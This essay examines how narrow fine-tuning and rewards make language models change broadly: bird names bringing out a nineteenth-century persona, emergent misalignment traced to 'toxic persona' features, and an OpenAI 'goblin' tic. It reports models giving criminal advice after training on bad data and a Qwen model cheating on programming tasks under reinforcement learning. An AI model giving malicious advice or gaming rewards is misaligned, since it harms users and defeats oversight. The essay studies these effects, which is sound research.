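After three names the two speakers are equally probable, and after five the nineteenth-century speaker is 100 times as probable as the other. The numbers are invented, and fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps instead of computing odds. But like this calculation, it strengthens whatever makes the training examples more probable.

However, the examples fit a much narrower rule equally well, which is to use old names for birds and modern language for everything else. More bird names in the training data wouldn't favour either explanation, so the data alone can't explain why the behaviour spread. The model must have been organised in a way that made the broad change easier to learn than the narrow one, which is why this anomaly is informative.

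Evidence from other fine-tuned models suggests why narrow training might easily produce a broad change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of ordinary web text. Even there, the differences in activations revealed the subject of the training. One model had been trained on false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added the activation difference to its activations as it wrote, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a cake recipe.

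They suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, a constant push towards that theme improves the model's predictions on all of them, and nothing in the data penalises the push on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect. Audubon's names all share the themes "bird" and "old", so a constant push may also explain the nineteenth-century answers, and a more varied training set might have prevented them. But a push towards "old" would lead to the telegraph only if the model already associated the telegraph with "old".

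### An old-fashioned style or an older world

The telegraph answer is some evidence that the model learned more than an old-fashioned style. A model that had learned only the style could describe a smartphone in Victorian prose, but it would have no reason to call the telegraph recent. However, a single answer like this could also be a stock detail of period writing.

Ye and colleagues built a test for other datasets that separates the two possibilities. Nine of its 81 questions are about the year, and the rest are about the present day, such as what causes disease or how people send money. A language model grades each answer on whether the speaker lives in a past era. The grading instructions include examples like these.

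| Question | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The date | A day in June 1874, with the post arriving by pneumatic dispatch | 1 |
| The decade | The 1920s, with the wireless and the motorcar as new marvels | 0.5 |
| How to light a home | A small brass lamp by the bed | 0.2 |
| The year | 2023, followed by a tag about the telegraph | 0 |

The brass lamp gets little credit because it sets a mood without placing the speaker in any period. A small Qwen model scored zero on the test before fine-tuning, so the questions alone don't prompt a historical persona.

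A test of style alone would be too easy to pass. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A second model then estimated when the fine-tuned model's output was written. Its estimates were very close to those for real texts from the period, about as close as for a model trained only on old books. But the dating model had never learned to tell authentic passages from anachronistic ones, so a text could match the period's style and still get facts wrong.

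In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B separately for 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, using 300 answers in each persona's voice. They then wrote a false statement into the model's side of the conversation, challenged it, and recorded whether the model defended it. The models defended falsehoods from the persona's own era, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light, 14.2% of the time, but other falsehoods on the same topics only 0.5% of the time. An archaic style alone wouldn't produce that difference, because a model needs to know which errors belong to the period.

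The study also shows that a persona can be convincing without changing much of what the model represents as true. The researchers trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, and scaled its scores so that false statements typically scored 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning raised the score of the era's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive method, which gives the model a written description of the character and trains it on the character's reflections, raised the score by 0.124 and increased the defence rate to 62%.

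These models learned from complete answers in character, and a prompt named the character during the test. The bird-name models had much less information about a character, so their persona might be shallower or different. The results still make it plausible that a bird-name model draws on real knowledge of a period while representing modern facts as true. A nineteenth-century answer is better evidence of that knowledge than of a belief that the year is 1870.

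### Persona features in models trained on bad advice

If fine-tuning can bring out a character the model already knows, that character should be visible in the model's activations. OpenAI's researchers found evidence of this in a different anomaly, *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues had discovered earlier in 2025 that after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

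*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each field. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

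To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder that splits GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They then tested each of the top 1,000 features by adding its direction to the activations while the model wrote. Ten features had the strongest control over misaligned answers.

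The most powerful feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by asking it to play someone else. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, such as in long passages of deliberately bad advice or the dialogue of fictional characters. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement.

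Strengthening the toxic-persona feature in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing the feature in the fine-tuned models reduced their misaligned answers. The researchers chose the strength of each change so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, which means a general breakdown of the model can't explain the results. These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps cause misaligned answers. The toxic-persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

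Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including villains and sarcastic ones. Training on bad advice strengthens these characters because they make bad advice more probable, and the model picks up their other habits too. The same mechanism would explain the effect of training on old bird names, with a nineteenth-century speaker in place of the villain. To test this directly, researchers could look for a feature that responds to nineteenth-century text, check whether it becomes more active after training on Audubon's names, and suppress it. If the model's answers about inventions became modern again, the two cases would have the same explanation.

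### How far the persona explanation goes

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think that talk of an evil persona makes the effect seem more uniform than it is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 chatbot questions were to the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, although they picked the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination.

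They also compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. On a broader set of questions, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the evil prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning and prompting are fundamentally different. But the four models differed widely with the evil prompt. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, and Olmo's figure was practically the same after fine-tuning. An evil prompt can evidently produce the negative correlation that is supposed to set fine-tuning apart.

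Another of their experiments is harder to explain with a single evil persona. They took a version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction associated with its misalignment, which reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%. Different training data can therefore cause misalignment along different directions. Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code produced the most distinctive mixture of features.

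Surface features of the data matter too. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, and this cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but that the apparent cure was largely due to differences in answer length. Wang and colleagues had restored GPT-4o almost completely with 120 examples of secure code, and it would be worth checking whether length played a part there too.

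These findings limit the persona explanation but don't replace it. Distance predicts which questions the training will affect, but explains little about why the answers sound like a villain's. If distance also matters for the bird names, nineteenth-century answers should be most common for questions that resemble the training prompts. A persona that took over completely would affect all questions about the present to a similar degree.

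### Where the goblins came from

The goblins came from training that rewarded a style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit first became clear in November 2025, when the company checked for verbal tics after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. Since GPT-5.1's launch, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%.

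The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators noticed where the goblins were. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which added a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation. It told the model to be a playful and wise mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The number of mentions per response was therefore

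$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

times as high with the Nerdy personality as without it.

This counted against the idea that the models had picked up an internet trend. If people online had started to write more about goblins, a model trained on their texts should use the word more under every personality. The argument isn't conclusive, because a prompt that asks for playful language makes any model more likely to mention goblins, and OpenAI acknowledges that the prompt partly explained the quirk. But the word also seemed to become more common from one release to the next, which suggested that training contributed.

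That training used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to be higher for answers containing either word.

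If creatures had no effect on the reward, it should favour them in about half of the datasets. The post doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 in favour. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more of the 21 would favour creatures about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways and may have been rewarded for that. Training would make the models use the word more either way. The audit also doesn't explain why the models mentioned goblins in the first place.

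### The feedback loop

Reinforcement learning can make a rare word common. Suppose one playful answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training doubles the odds of such an answer. After ten rounds the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times higher, and about half of the answers mention one. The real growth was certainly less regular, but this invented example shows why a slight preference is enough to make the word common.

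The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it doesn't immediately explain the goblins in other answers. OpenAI tracked the word during training and found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. That fits a simple change inside the model, such as adding 2.3 to the logit of "goblin" in every context, which would make the odds of the word about ten times as high. A probability of 1% would rise to about 9%, and one of 0.01% to about 0.1%. Most mentions would still appear in Nerdy answers, because those had more to begin with.

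OpenAI describes a loop that could then spread the habit further. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the model produces the tic more often in its practice answers. Some of these answers later become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. The next model then produces the tic even more readily, and its answers can enter the training data in turn.

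A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 supported this account. The data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop is weak evidence about training, because the personality's prompt accounted for two thirds of the goblin mentions, and withdrawing it would reduce them even if the weights stayed the same. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence because it never launched with the Nerdy personality. It still mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit didn't need the prompt.

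The company removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. As a stopgap, engineers added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex. OpenAI's post doesn't describe a controlled experiment training the same model with and without the reward, so the loop is an inference, though a well-supported one.

### Goblins in smaller models

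Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the behaviour in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each run, they fine-tuned a model under one of 15 system prompts on answers that always included the word "Goblin", then counted how often the word appeared under the other prompts.

How far goblin mentions spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt. After training under the bland "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others, a gap of about 17 percentage points. After training under a "playful mentor" prompt, which resembles Nerdy, the gap was about 62 points.

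Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that leaves the model close to its default changes this shared persona, so the new habit appears everywhere. Training under a more unusual prompt mostly changes a local persona, so the habit spreads less. They measured how far each prompt shifted the original models' average activations from those without a system prompt. Across the goblin habit and three other trained behaviours, a larger shift went with less spreading, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

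This suggests that the Nerdy reward alone might have left most of the goblins in Nerdy answers. Reusing outputs in general fine-tuning data could have spread them much further. When the small models had an earlier round of goblin training without a system prompt, the average gap after later training under other prompts was 4.8 percentage points instead of 63.5. The large gap for the playful mentor is consistent with OpenAI's finding of nearly equal relative growth, because a tenfold rise from a tiny probability is still small in percentage points.

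The comparison is limited because these models imitated texts full of goblins and received no reward for them. In an experiment with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on programming tasks under a prompt that cast it as a programmer. It cheated in about 50% of answers under that prompt and in 42% to 55% under three others, one of which prohibited cheating. So a rewarded behaviour can also spread to other prompts without reuse of the model's outputs.

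Zhao and colleagues largely limited goblin mentions to the training prompt by adding a penalty for changes to the answers the model gives without a system prompt. For the Qwen model trained as a helpful assistant, mentions under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. This makes it less likely that the model could learn to use the word only by also using it under other prompts.

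### A reward and an association

The goblins and the nineteenth-century answers are both systematic, but the goblins mainly reveal what the reward favoured. If the reward had favoured metaphors about fruit, ChatGPT would probably have used those instead, and this would have shown nothing about how it represents fruit. By contrast, the telegraph in the nineteenth-century answers wasn't in the bird data. The model supplied it from what it had learned about the period when people used those names.

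The other creatures, such as raccoons and pigeons, are a possible exception. They would suggest that the model groups these creatures with goblins and gremlins as material for whimsical metaphors if the reward had favoured only goblins and gremlins. But OpenAI describes a reward for metaphors with creatures in general, which could have encouraged each of them directly.

Follow-up questions could show how much knowledge underlies either habit. A model that links the bird names to an era should give a year, a monarch and a treatment for fever that fit the same few decades. If its answers mixed the 1830s with the 1920s, a loose association with "old things" would explain the habit better than a coherent picture of the nineteenth century. The goblin habit gives no basis for predicting how a model will answer when asked where goblins live.

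A reward can also bring out associations, even though it is a single number for each answer and conveys much less than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a program that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" persona, which the program had not specified.
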